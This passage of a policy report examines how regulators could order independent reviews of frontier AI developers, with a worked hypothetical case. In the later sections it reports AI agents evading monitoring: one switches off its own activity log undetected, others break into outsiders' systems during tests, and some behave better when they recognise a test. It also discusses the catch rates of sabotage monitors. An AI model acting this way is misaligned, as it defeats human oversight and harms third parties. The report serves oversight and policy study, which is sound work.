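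The Treasury does not disclose which companies it is assessing, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, so it could be considering an AI developer without the public knowing. But the legal test for designation may be hard for a developer to meet. A chatbot that helps bank staff write emails could fail for a week without threatening anyone's savings. The case for designation would be strong if many banks relied on the same model to approve payments or manage trading risks and could not replace it quickly.

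PYMNTS reports that in July 2026 a review commissioned by the FCA and led by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, recommended that the FCA consider whether models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic should fall within its remit if they become more important in consumer finance. More than a quarter of British consumers trust such tools for financial advice, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Bringing chatbots' advice within the FCA's remit would allow reviews of whether that advice harms customers, even if the service never fails.

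Two existing rules give a reviewer some access to developers that nobody has designated. The first requires a company's suppliers to help its reviewer. Amazon's cloud business sells access to Anthropic's Claude models, so Anthropic might have to answer questions in a review of that service.

The second rule is in section 166 itself. Since 2021 the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* has let the FCA order a report from any company that provides a service to an "FCA investment firm", roughly an investment firm whose financial soundness the FCA supervises. If such a firm bought a chatbot directly from its developer, the FCA could in principle order a report from the developer, even if the developer had not been designated. However, Parliament added this power along with new rules on investment firms' financial soundness, so a developer could reasonably object to questions unrelated to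 its customer's business.

### The competition version

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has had a similar power since January 2025, under section 79 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. It covers companies that the CMA has designated as having "strategic market status" and companies that it is investigating for designation. Designation requires entrenched market power in a digital activity. The CMA can choose the skilled person in the same ways as the FCA, and the company pays. The report must help the CMA with its work on digital markets, such as deciding whether to designate a company or checking whether a designated company obeys the CMA's conduct rules.

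In October 2025 the CMA designated Google in general search, and Apple and Google in mobile platforms. The search designation covered the AI-written summaries that appear with Google's results but not the Gemini assistant.

A review could be useful because outsiders cannot easily see how Google produces the summaries. For example, if the CMA required Google to let publishers keep their articles out of the summaries, a skilled person could publish 500 test pages, opt half of them out, and check which ones the summaries used. The CMA could also ask whether Google favoured its own services in the summaries. It could not ask whether the underlying model would help someone make a weapon, because that question is unrelated to competition.

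Section 79 applies to a specialist developer only if the CMA designates it or opens an investigation into whether to designate it. It is unclear whether the CMA has yet ordered a report from anyone.

### The data protection version

The Information Commissioner enforces data protection law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the Commissioner with a body called the Information Commission, and lets the regulator require a company to commission a report from an "approved person". This power has been in force since February 2026. Any company subject to British data protection law, including a specialist AI developer, can receive such a demand without first being designated.

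The company nominates a reviewer first, and the data protection regulator must approve the nominee if satisfied that the person is suitable. The regulator can choose someone else only if the nominee is unsuitable or the company nominates nobody. The company, which also pays for the report, can therefore pick the most agreeable of several suitable consultancies. This gives it more influence than it would have under section 166, where the FCA can appoint its own reviewer from the start.

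The regulator decides what the report must cover, but the purpose must be to assess whether the company complies with data protection law. That includes technical questions about a model. A reviewer could run thousands of prompts designed to make a chatbot repeat real people's addresses or medical details from its training data, and check whether the company's filters prevent this. The reviewer could also examine whether the company had a lawful basis for training on people's posts. These questions apply even to a model the company has not released, because training it can involve personal data.

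In February 2026 the Information Commissioner opened formal investigations into X and xAI over Grok's sexualised images of real people. An approved person's report could help establish how Grok came to produce the images, though it is unclear whether the Commissioner has required one in this case or any other.

### Questions that fall between the regulators

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose model to banks and the public, and keeps a more capable one for its own researchers. Suppose the Treasury and the CMA have both designated the company, which gives the regulators their widest powers over it. The table shows what they could probably ask a reviewer.

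| Question | Financial regulators | CMA | Data protection regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could banks keep making payments if the model failed for a day? | Yes, if the service is systemic | No | No |
| Does the company favour its own products in the model's answers? | No | Yes, if the designation covers the activity | No |
| Can users extract strangers' medical details from the model? | Only if this threatens the service to banks | No | Yes |
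| Could a thief copy the internal model? | Only where the same weakness threatens the service to banks | No | Only where the same weakness exposes personal data |
| Could the internal model help an amateur make a biological weapon? | No | No | No |
| Does the internal model disobey its developers or hide what it is doing? | No | No | No |

Ofcom could also ask about illegal or harmful content if its Act covered the chatbot, but it would have no more power than the others to ask the last two questions.

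An overlap could help with the question about theft, for example. A reviewer checking whether outsiders could steal customers' conversations would examine staff passwords, access logs and network defences, some of which may also protect the internal model. But if the company stored the model on separate computers, the reviewer would have no reason to examine them.

A joint review would not solve this problem, because each regulator could ask only the questions it already had the power to ask. Parliament would have to give one regulator responsibility for the dangers of the model itself, including before its release.

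## Who chooses the auditor in AI laws and proposals

Illinois and the European Union have passed laws under which outsiders can examine the dangers of AI models themselves, which existing British powers barely cover. The Illinois law has the developer hire its own auditor, while under the EU law the European Commission picks the experts. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would require the largest developers to hire from a list of organisations licensed by the government.

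### Illinois leaves the choice to the developer

Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Cooley notes that California and New York also regulate these companies but don't require independent audits.

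The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its audit rule to developers that build the largest models and have revenue above $500 million a year. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, by helping someone make a weapon, committing serious crimes without human oversight or evading human control. Every year, an outside auditor must check whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework.

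No official has to approve the auditor. The auditor must have relevant expertise, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. These rules address the most direct pressure over fees, but the prospect of later work could still influence the auditor. The developer chooses the auditor again each year, and the Act sets no limit on how long one auditor can stay. Even in Gujarat, plants had to change auditors after three years. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could sell the developer consulting services.

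The developer also controls much of the scope. The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, such as protecting unreleased models from theft, but the developer decides which capabilities count as dangerous and which safeguards are enough. If a developer promises in its framework to test each new model with 50 questions about biological weapons, the auditor can confirm that it asked all 50, but the Act does not require an opinion on whether 50 were enough. Facebook's privacy assessors had the same problem, because the company had chosen the standard.

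The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, but the developer may restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The developer receives the finished report and has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer can still redact the report if those officials ask for access to it. They can therefore see less than the FCA, which can call for a reviewer's drafts and working papers.

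A developer that skips its audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations. The Act contains no penalty for an auditor who writes a lenient report. In the fee-and-penalty model, the auditor's reputation is then the main deterrent, and leniency is unlikely to be detected when officials cannot insist on the full report. Developers also have a reason to prefer tactful auditors, since Cooley warns its clients that audit reports "may inadvertently become roadmaps for regulators".

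### The FRONTIER Act would add a licence

Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that its contents come from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

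The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to hire an auditor every year on almost the same terms as in Illinois. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation. An Under Secretary of Commerce would license these verifiers.

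To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and had adequate testing methods. The bill leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary, who would have to work out how a verifier could be independent of an industry that supplies most of its income. The thresholds are so high that few companies would need a verifier, so a verifier that lost one client could lose a large share of its revenue. Linda DeAngelo argued that an auditor's other clients discourage leniency, but this effect would be weak for a verifier with so few clients.

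Verifiers would have a broader task than auditors in Illinois. They would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate, including for models used only inside the company, so a verifier would have to consider whether 50 questions were enough. However, the bill sets a loose standard, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about that, which would also make a lenient verifier harder to detect.

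On access and reporting, the bill is much stronger than the Illinois law:

- The verifier could question staff and examine systems as well as documents, and would have to report any important limit on its access.
- At least every six months, it would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, so the developer would have no formal chance to edit a draft.
- If a favourable finding stopped being true, the verifier would have seven days to say so.
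- It would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce about an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary could then suspend work on the model or its use.

The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. The rules for section 166 reviews have no such back-check. But the bill doesn't require officials to check any fixed share of reports, or to use a different verifier when they do.

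The main risk to a verifier would be losing its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if a model the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception would give verifiers a good reason to report problems, though it may also encourage long, defensive lists of recommendations. Officials might hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three verifiers existed. The bill would protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

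Supporters of licensed verifiers expect competition to improve them. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, held a workshop on it in February 2026. The workshop summary, *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, predicts "a race to the top on evaluations". Whether that happens depends on what developers look for in a verifier. If insurers and customers demanded rigorous checks, developers might pay for them, but the workshop's panellists thought industry demand for independent assurance was still too weak. Without that demand, verifiers that met the licensing standard would compete by charging less and going easier on developers. The threat of losing a licence may not prevent this, since many auditors in Gujarat invented readings even though the regulator could strike them off for dishonesty.

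### In the EU, the Commission chooses

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can evaluate a model under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act when other information is not enough to tell whether its developer is obeying the law. It can also investigate a model's systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. Article 92 does not require regular evaluations, so a developer that attracts no suspicion may never face one.

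The European Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it choose them from a standing list, from the scientific panel or through public procurement. The developer can object to an expert's independence but has no right to propose an expert.

When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether the expert has done evaluations for the Commission before, an unusual precaution against a reviewer becoming dependent on the regulator. The regulation has no rule against an expert taking work from the developer once the appointment ends. It is stricter with the outside advisers who read confidential case files for a developer facing a fine. They must tell the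 Commission if they join that company or a competitor within three years.

The Commission can demand deeper access than either American text guarantees. This may include source code, the infrastructure that runs the model, and the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The experts can have as much access as the developer's employees, or more. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did, because a developer could otherwise read the test questions and train the model to pass them.

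Neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires the developer to pay for the experts. The European Commission pays members of the scientific panel under its own rules. This is therefore closer to direct government inspection with hired experts than to a skilled person review.

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: very large developers | EU AI Act, Article 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits begin in 2028 | Bill | Law; applies since August 2026 |
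| Selection | Developer | Developer, from licensed verifiers | Commission |
| Scope | Compliance with the Act and the developer's own framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | Compliance with the AI Act, or systemic risks |
| Payment | Developer, whatever the findings | Not stated; presumably the developer | No charge to the developer |
| Access | Necessary materials, under the developer's security rules | Documents, staff and systems | What the Commission specifies, including code and weights |
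| Publication | Developer publishes a redacted report; officials receive the same version | Developer publishes a redacted report; Under Secretary receives the full one | No duty to publish |
| Discipline of the reviewer | None in the Act | Loss of licence | Commission can end the appointment |

### Which evaluations the government should run itself

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from nine regulated industries, including aviation, medical software, accounting and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checking a company's claims was expensive, and the information was sensitive. They were also more involved where a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, officials help design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it.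 For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials oversee the auditors.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most dangerous tests, especially those that need access to an AI model's inner workings. For example, weapons experts might spend a long time trying to extract dangerous help from a model before its release. Private auditors overseen by a public body could check a company's governance and most of its security, and run standard tests that need only the model's answers.

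The study describes how industries divide the work but does not measure which arrangements catch more problems. Aviation may rely on officials as much because of its history as because of its risks. The argument about sensitive information is more convincing, since every additional outside firm that learns how to extract weapons advice from a model could leak the method.

A government following this advice would need hundreds of auditing staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States. Stein and colleagues reached that figure by taking the number of public auditing staff per billion dollars of revenue in other industries and applying it to an AI industry worth $25 billion a year:

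| Industry | Public auditing staff | Staff per $1bn of revenue | Equivalent for a $25bn AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1,822 | 28.9 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.5 | 100–200 |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | 66.7 | 1,250–2,000 |

The nuclear figure is uncertain because it is scaled up from just 36 people. Revenue is also a poor guide to how much testing is needed, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. If the same few companies doubled their sales, the estimated number of inspectors needed would also double.

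Their estimates for individual tests can be used to check the figure of "hundreds". Four kinds of demanding evaluation, including expert attacks on the model and studies of how people use it, might each occupy 10 to 100 people for a month, or 40 to 400 person-months in total for each model. If six developers each released two major models a year, the work would need 40 to 400 full-time staff. "Hundreds" therefore looks reasonable, though towards the upper end of that range, but only if a government does all these tests itself.

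### What "Frontier AI Auditing" asks for

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) favours a larger role for private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise. Some of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well but also have an interest in how the market develops.

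They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides and can mainly describe a particular system. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor needs more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

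The levels would make the Illinois audits easier to interpret. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for such work as nascent. Two developers could both publish clean reports in 2028 after audits of very different depth. If the reports stated their levels, readers would know which one deserved more trust.

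To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want:

- compulsory disclosure of financial ties;
- waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the AI industry, in either direction;
- standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor;
- an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, under standards approved by the government.

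They also want companies to be able to correct factual errors without gaining influence over the conclusions.

Standard contracts would stop a developer from demanding softer terms, but a developer that chose its own auditor could still choose the most lenient one. The executive summary calls for exploring payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine, but it doesn't recommend a specific one.

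### Proposals to take the choice away from developers

Several prominent proposals come close to applying the skilled person arrangement to frontier developers, but none, in Britain or elsewhere, appears to apply all of it, with a regulator choosing the reviewer and the developer paying for the review.

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) argues that there are significant benefits to having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or to paying auditors from a central fund. Its reasons are that technology companies can bind auditors with confidentiality agreements, and that auditors have financial conflicts of interest and compete for the companies' business. It also suggests an oversight board that could discipline bad auditors, make companies change auditors periodically, and stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit.

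*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) proposes giving early access to new models to a group of auditors the developer did not select. This would prevent a developer from picking sympathetic auditors and giving the public an unjustified impression of its model. The paper does not specify who should choose the auditors.

Stein and colleagues suggest appointing auditors from a pool according to their expertise, and funding outside auditors partly from industry fees. This would separate funding from the choice of auditor. The fees would come from the industry, but not necessarily from the developer under review.

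The British debate has focused on whether to have a regulator at all. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, calls for a new regulator for the most powerful models and compulsory testing before release, but does not discuss who would choose or pay an auditor. The government's AI Security Institute now tests models only with the developers' cooperation. Ritchie would keep it separate from the new regulator so that developers could share concerns without fearing punishment. The regulator would then need another source of expertise, which skilled persons might provide.

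Nobody seems to have proposed the full arrangement, so most objections to it come from arguments for other designs. One objection, raised at Fathom's workshop, is that governments lack the speed and technical knowledge to keep up. This matters less when a regulator only chooses the reviewer than when it runs the tests itself, although a regulator that understands little about AI may still choose badly. Stein and colleagues warn that public tendering is inflexible. A standing list like the Commission's would reduce the delay from tendering.

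Political influence is a more serious concern. A government could use its choice of reviewer to punish a company it disliked, and X has accused the FTC of pressing X's assessor to find fault. Drawing the reviewer at random from a list of qualified candidates would protect against both a hostile regulator and a developer seeking leniency, if the list were long enough.

Legislators could let the state appoint the auditors and still have developers pay for them. From January 2027, Illinois will charge large developers a share of what it costs the state to run its AI law, and legislators could add the auditors' fees to that charge.

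## How a skilled person review of a frontier AI developer would work

In October 2026 the American non-profit evaluator METR published a review of part of a risk report by the AI developer Anthropic. The review is one of the closest precedents for a skilled person review of a frontier developer, although no regulator ordered it and Anthropic could have stopped its publication.

### What METR could check at Anthropic

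Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) made eight claims about misalignment, which occurs when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It argued, for example, that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

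Anthropic chose METR and also largely set the questions, because METR was assessing Anthropic's own argument. METR apparently received no fee. It says on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it makes significant use of free access to their models.

METR's reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could redact any part of the review but removed nothing, and METR made minor changes after the company's feedback without altering its conclusions. Examples in the internal report that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

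METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It also thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. These reasons matter more than the conclusion, because capabilities are likely to grow with each new model.

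The table shows what a legal power like section 166 would have changed.

| | METR's October review | The same review under a power like section 166 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Anthropic chose | Regulator approves or appoints |
| Questions | Whether Anthropic's argument held up | Whatever the regulator put in its notice |
| Payment | Apparently none, apart from free use of models | Anthropic pays |
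| Evidence | The internal risk report | Records and staff, under a duty to assist |
| Blocking the report | Anthropic could veto or redact it | Anthropic could not keep it from the regulator |
| What the public sees | The whole review | Usually nothing |

A regulator's order would have made METR's access more predictable, because how much METR saw in each review depended on its agreement with Anthropic. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it received the report and other non-public evidence. An order would not have given METR better ways to measure misalignment, and the public might have learned less.

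Anthropic has since given METR much of what a law could have required. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before METR's review, announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have equipment and workspace at Anthropic and can use its internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in certain categories and decides what falls within those categories.

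METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on deeper access. The evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but the deeper access led them to think it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

The public could check less of the evidence, however. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know that important evidence is missing but can't judge it. In a compulsory review, a regulator could judge the evidence withheld from the public.

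METR takes no fee that Anthropic could withhold, but in the fee-and-penalty model, future access can tempt a reviewer to be lenient just as future fees can. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them if they are difficult. There is no public evidence that this knowledge has softened a finding, and METR has criticised Anthropic bluntly. In May 2026, it judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" (METR, 2026).

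METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in at least four reviews, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic may have been right each time, but outsiders can't confirm this without a back-check.

### An invented case: Larkfield

Suppose Parliament has made one regulator responsible for catastrophic risks from AI models and given it a power like section 166. Larkfield, an invented American developer with an office in London, announces that catastrophic risk from its models is low. It relies heavily on a monitoring system that, in Larkfield's own tests, caught 95% of attempts by AI agents to sabotage the company's work.

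A former employee then tells the regulator that an agent switched off its own activity log for six hours and the monitor did not detect it. Larkfield confirms this and says the incident was isolated, but won't explain how it knows that. The regulator orders a review.

METR's experience suggests that the results could quickly go out of date. It published its review of Anthropic's February report in May, and its October review covered models as they stood on 15 July, 97 days earlier. Developers can now release new models only weeks apart. If Larkfield released one every six weeks and the review took twelve, Larkfield would have replaced the reviewed model twice by the time the reviewer reported.

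The regulator can reduce this problem by asking about the monitoring system, which Larkfield will keep using as its models change. It could also keep a reviewer at the company between reviews. A reviewer who already knew the systems might check a new release in two weeks. But keeping six reviewers at each of six developers would take 36 people, about as many as METR's entire staff, which Gyges puts at 35. Resident reviewers may also come to share the company's views. The regulator could move them between companies every year or two, but would then have to pay for newcomers to learn each system.

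### Writing the questions

Larkfield's word "low" is hard to test. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's agents, adds that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. A developer may also have trained its models to do well on the tests it reports.

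Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

A regulator without its own experts might just ask whether the risk is low and receive an essay. The government's AI Security Institute could help it write narrower questions:

1. Did the monitor cover every AI agent that Larkfield used internally over the past six months?
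2. What share of 200 new sabotage attempts, written by the reviewer, does the monitor catch?
3. Does the evidence support the word "low", and what evidence would change the answer?

The reviewer can establish the monitor's coverage from Larkfield's records and measure its catch rate by experiment. Two competent reviewers could still disagree about what counts as "low", so the regulator asks for reasons that someone else could examine. The institute would have to spend staff time on this and might lose some goodwill among developers whose cooperation it needs.

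Cotra would probably find these questions too narrowly defined. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and looking for ways to test them. The regulator could reserve a fifth of the reviewer's time for inquiries the reviewer chooses. This might uncover a problem nobody thought to ask about, but it would make the bill harder to predict. Firms already complain that section 166 reviews can grow.

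### Finding a reviewer

The regulator will probably find it hardest to choose a reviewer who is both qualified and independent. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the OpenAI incident is married to a man who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. METR replied that the board appointment came after the investigation had ended.

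Gyges points out that METR shares a research centre with some AI developers' staff. He says METR also received $10 million through a programme funded by a charity whose main backers are investors in Anthropic. He thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

None of this shows that METR is biased, and people who have worked for developers are often the best qualified to examine them. METR has also tightened its rules. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it would take donations from some developers' employees, but it now refuses them. She also described how rapidly rising pay at AI companies made it harder to recruit researchers, so the shortage may last.

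A strict conflict rule would make the shortage worse. In a pilot exercise, METR assessed the risk of AI agents acting out of control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. A rule that excluded anyone who had worked with a developer in the past three years could bar METR from reviewing any of those four developers.

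New entrants will help only partly. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That could train many more reviewers, but Accenture would be a poor choice to review Anthropic for a regulator because the two companies are building this business together.

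The regulator chooses Larkfield's reviewer from a standing panel of ten organisations. Six have worked for Larkfield in the past three years, so the regulator excludes them and picks one of the other four at random. The chosen organisation knows computer security well but has little experience with AI agents, so the regulator lets it borrow two specialists from an excluded organisation. They can help design tests but cannot write conclusions. This requires an extra contract and adds two weeks, and the specialists could still make the tests too easy.

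The regulator signs the contract, pays the reviewer and recovers the money from Larkfield, so Larkfield cannot withhold the fee. The reviewer also agrees not to work for Larkfield for two years after the review. This is a serious loss of business because there are so few developers to work for. To compensate, a levy on all developers pays panel members a retainer between reviews, much as a central pool paid auditors in Gujarat. Careful developers will object that they are paying for the oversight of careless ones.

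### Getting into the company

Larkfield keeps its most capable model on computers in California, where a British regulator would struggle to enforce an order. Parliament could make cooperation a condition of selling models in Britain, but banning sales by a developer that refused would also hurt its British customers, and would put little pressure on a developer with few of them. The American government might also object, since Curi reports that the White House prefers to let the industry regulate itself.

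Sharing reviews with other regulators would be less confrontational. METR already has a contract to give the European AI Office technical help, so a reviewer can work for more than one authority. But each regulator would have to accept some questions written by another.

In this example Larkfield cooperates, because British banks are valuable customers. The reviewer then has to protect the information it sees. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an opening METR had accidentally left. METR (2026) believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

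Leaving the model and records on Larkfield's machines is safest, but Larkfield could then watch the reviewer and adjust the monitor after seeing the first few sabotage attempts. The reviewer therefore writes all 200 attempts on its own computers and runs them in one session. Larkfield has to switch off any logs that would let it keep a copy, as the European Commission can already require.

Testing can also be dangerous. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on tests of how well Anthropic's Mythos 5 model could hack. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task and affected real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was then its standard practice, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models were off.

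Larkfield's reviewer runs its tests without internet access, which makes them less realistic. An agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its risk report.

Searching the records is a bigger job than running the tests. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had broken into outsiders' systems during evaluations, which it disclosed in July 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company found a fourth in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Gathering records for an outside reviewer can therefore expose a problem before the reviewer reads them.

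Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious. No team of people could repeat that search by hand, and a random sample of a few hundred transcripts would almost certainly miss four incidents among 481 million.

Larkfield's reviewer also needs an automated search, but using Larkfield's own model would mean relying on the product under review. The reviewer instead installs another developer's freely downloadable model on Larkfield's machines. That model may be weaker and miss more, but it is less likely to miss the same things Larkfield's model would. The reviewer also interviews 25 employees without their managers present, and the former employee who reported the incident.

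### The draft and the published report

Larkfield's monitor catches 170 of the 200 sabotage attempts, or 85%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is plausibly between 80% and 90%, below the 95% that Larkfield reported. The reviewer finds that Larkfield had adjusted the monitor using the same kinds of attempt that it later used in its own test, which probably explains the gap.

The regulator and Larkfield receive the draft on the same day. Larkfield shows that 11 of the 30 missed attempts would have been impossible on its real systems, so the reviewer drops them and the rate rises to 90%. If the regulator had banned comments on drafts, as Ofcom generally intends to, this mistake might have remained in the final report.

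Larkfield also asks the reviewer to replace "the evidence does not support" with "the evidence could better support". The reviewer refuses and records both requests. METR let readers make a similar comparison in May 2026 by publishing its original review of Anthropic's report alongside one that anticipated the company's corrections, with an appendix on the differences.

Larkfield then asks the regulator to leave out of the published report a description of how the monitor works, which could help an attacker avoid it. It also asks the regulator to leave out the 90% figure, which is merely embarrassing. The regulator publishes the figure but withholds the description, and the reviewer adds a statement on whether its conclusions depend on anything left out. Under Anthropic's arrangement with METR, the company, not a regulator, would decide whether the figure fell into a protected category.

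Cotra argues that publishing the evidence makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly evaluators, because outsiders can judge the evaluators too. In Larkfield's case, the public still can't see everything, though the regulator can. But the regulator must then protect another set of secrets and may have to defend its decisions in court.

### After the report

The AI Security Institute rechecks a fifth of the tests by writing 40 new sabotage attempts. Forty attempts are too few to confirm a 90% catch rate precisely, but if the monitor caught only 25, something would be badly wrong with the first result. The institute also rereads some of the transcripts that the reviewer classed as harmless.

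The regulator still has to decide whether 90% is good enough, without a settled standard. A monitor that misses one attempt in ten might be adequate for agents that tidy up spreadsheets but not for agents that help train the next model. Results from different evaluators may not help much. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, warned in October that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, EconoTimes reports. The regulator could build a standard gradually by publishing its reasons in each case, but it would judge the first few developers by rules it had not yet written down.

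The regulator orders Larkfield to improve the monitor within eight weeks and to keep agents off the most sensitive work until a retest. It can do this only if Parliament has given it the power to order fixes as well as reports. Without enough enforcement powers, even a severe report may lead to no penalty, as happened at RBS.

Eight reviewers working for 12 weeks at £10,000 a week each would cost £960,000. A back-check costing a fifth as much would bring the total to about £1.15 million. A large developer could easily afford this, and it is less than half the average bill for the section 166 reviews completed in 2025/26.

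### Skilled persons or public inspectors

The best reason to use skilled persons is that a regulator could order its first review soon, before it had hired a full team of inspectors. The developer would pay for the review. Consultancies and non-profits may also be able to pay higher salaries than a government department. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that outsiders with good access can find weaknesses that do not appear in a company's public report.

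Gyges makes a strong case for public inspection over skilled person reviews. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the officials who supervise banks from inside. Gyges replies that bank supervisors work for the government, and that no bank can opt out of supervision. Developers could not opt out of a compulsory review either, but reviewers could still have friends, former colleagues and future customers among the developers. A public inspector depends less on developers for work, although a developer could still offer the inspector a job.

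Direct inspection may not require many more experts than the regulator already needs. In the Larkfield example, public staff write the questions, approve the reviewer, read the draft, decide on redactions, repeat some of the tests and judge the result. A regulator that can do all this well could do much of the review itself. Reviewing six developers once a year on Larkfield's scale would take 576 weeks of work, or about 13 full-time staff. A shortage of public experts is therefore a better argument for using skilled persons in the first few years than for relying on them permanently.

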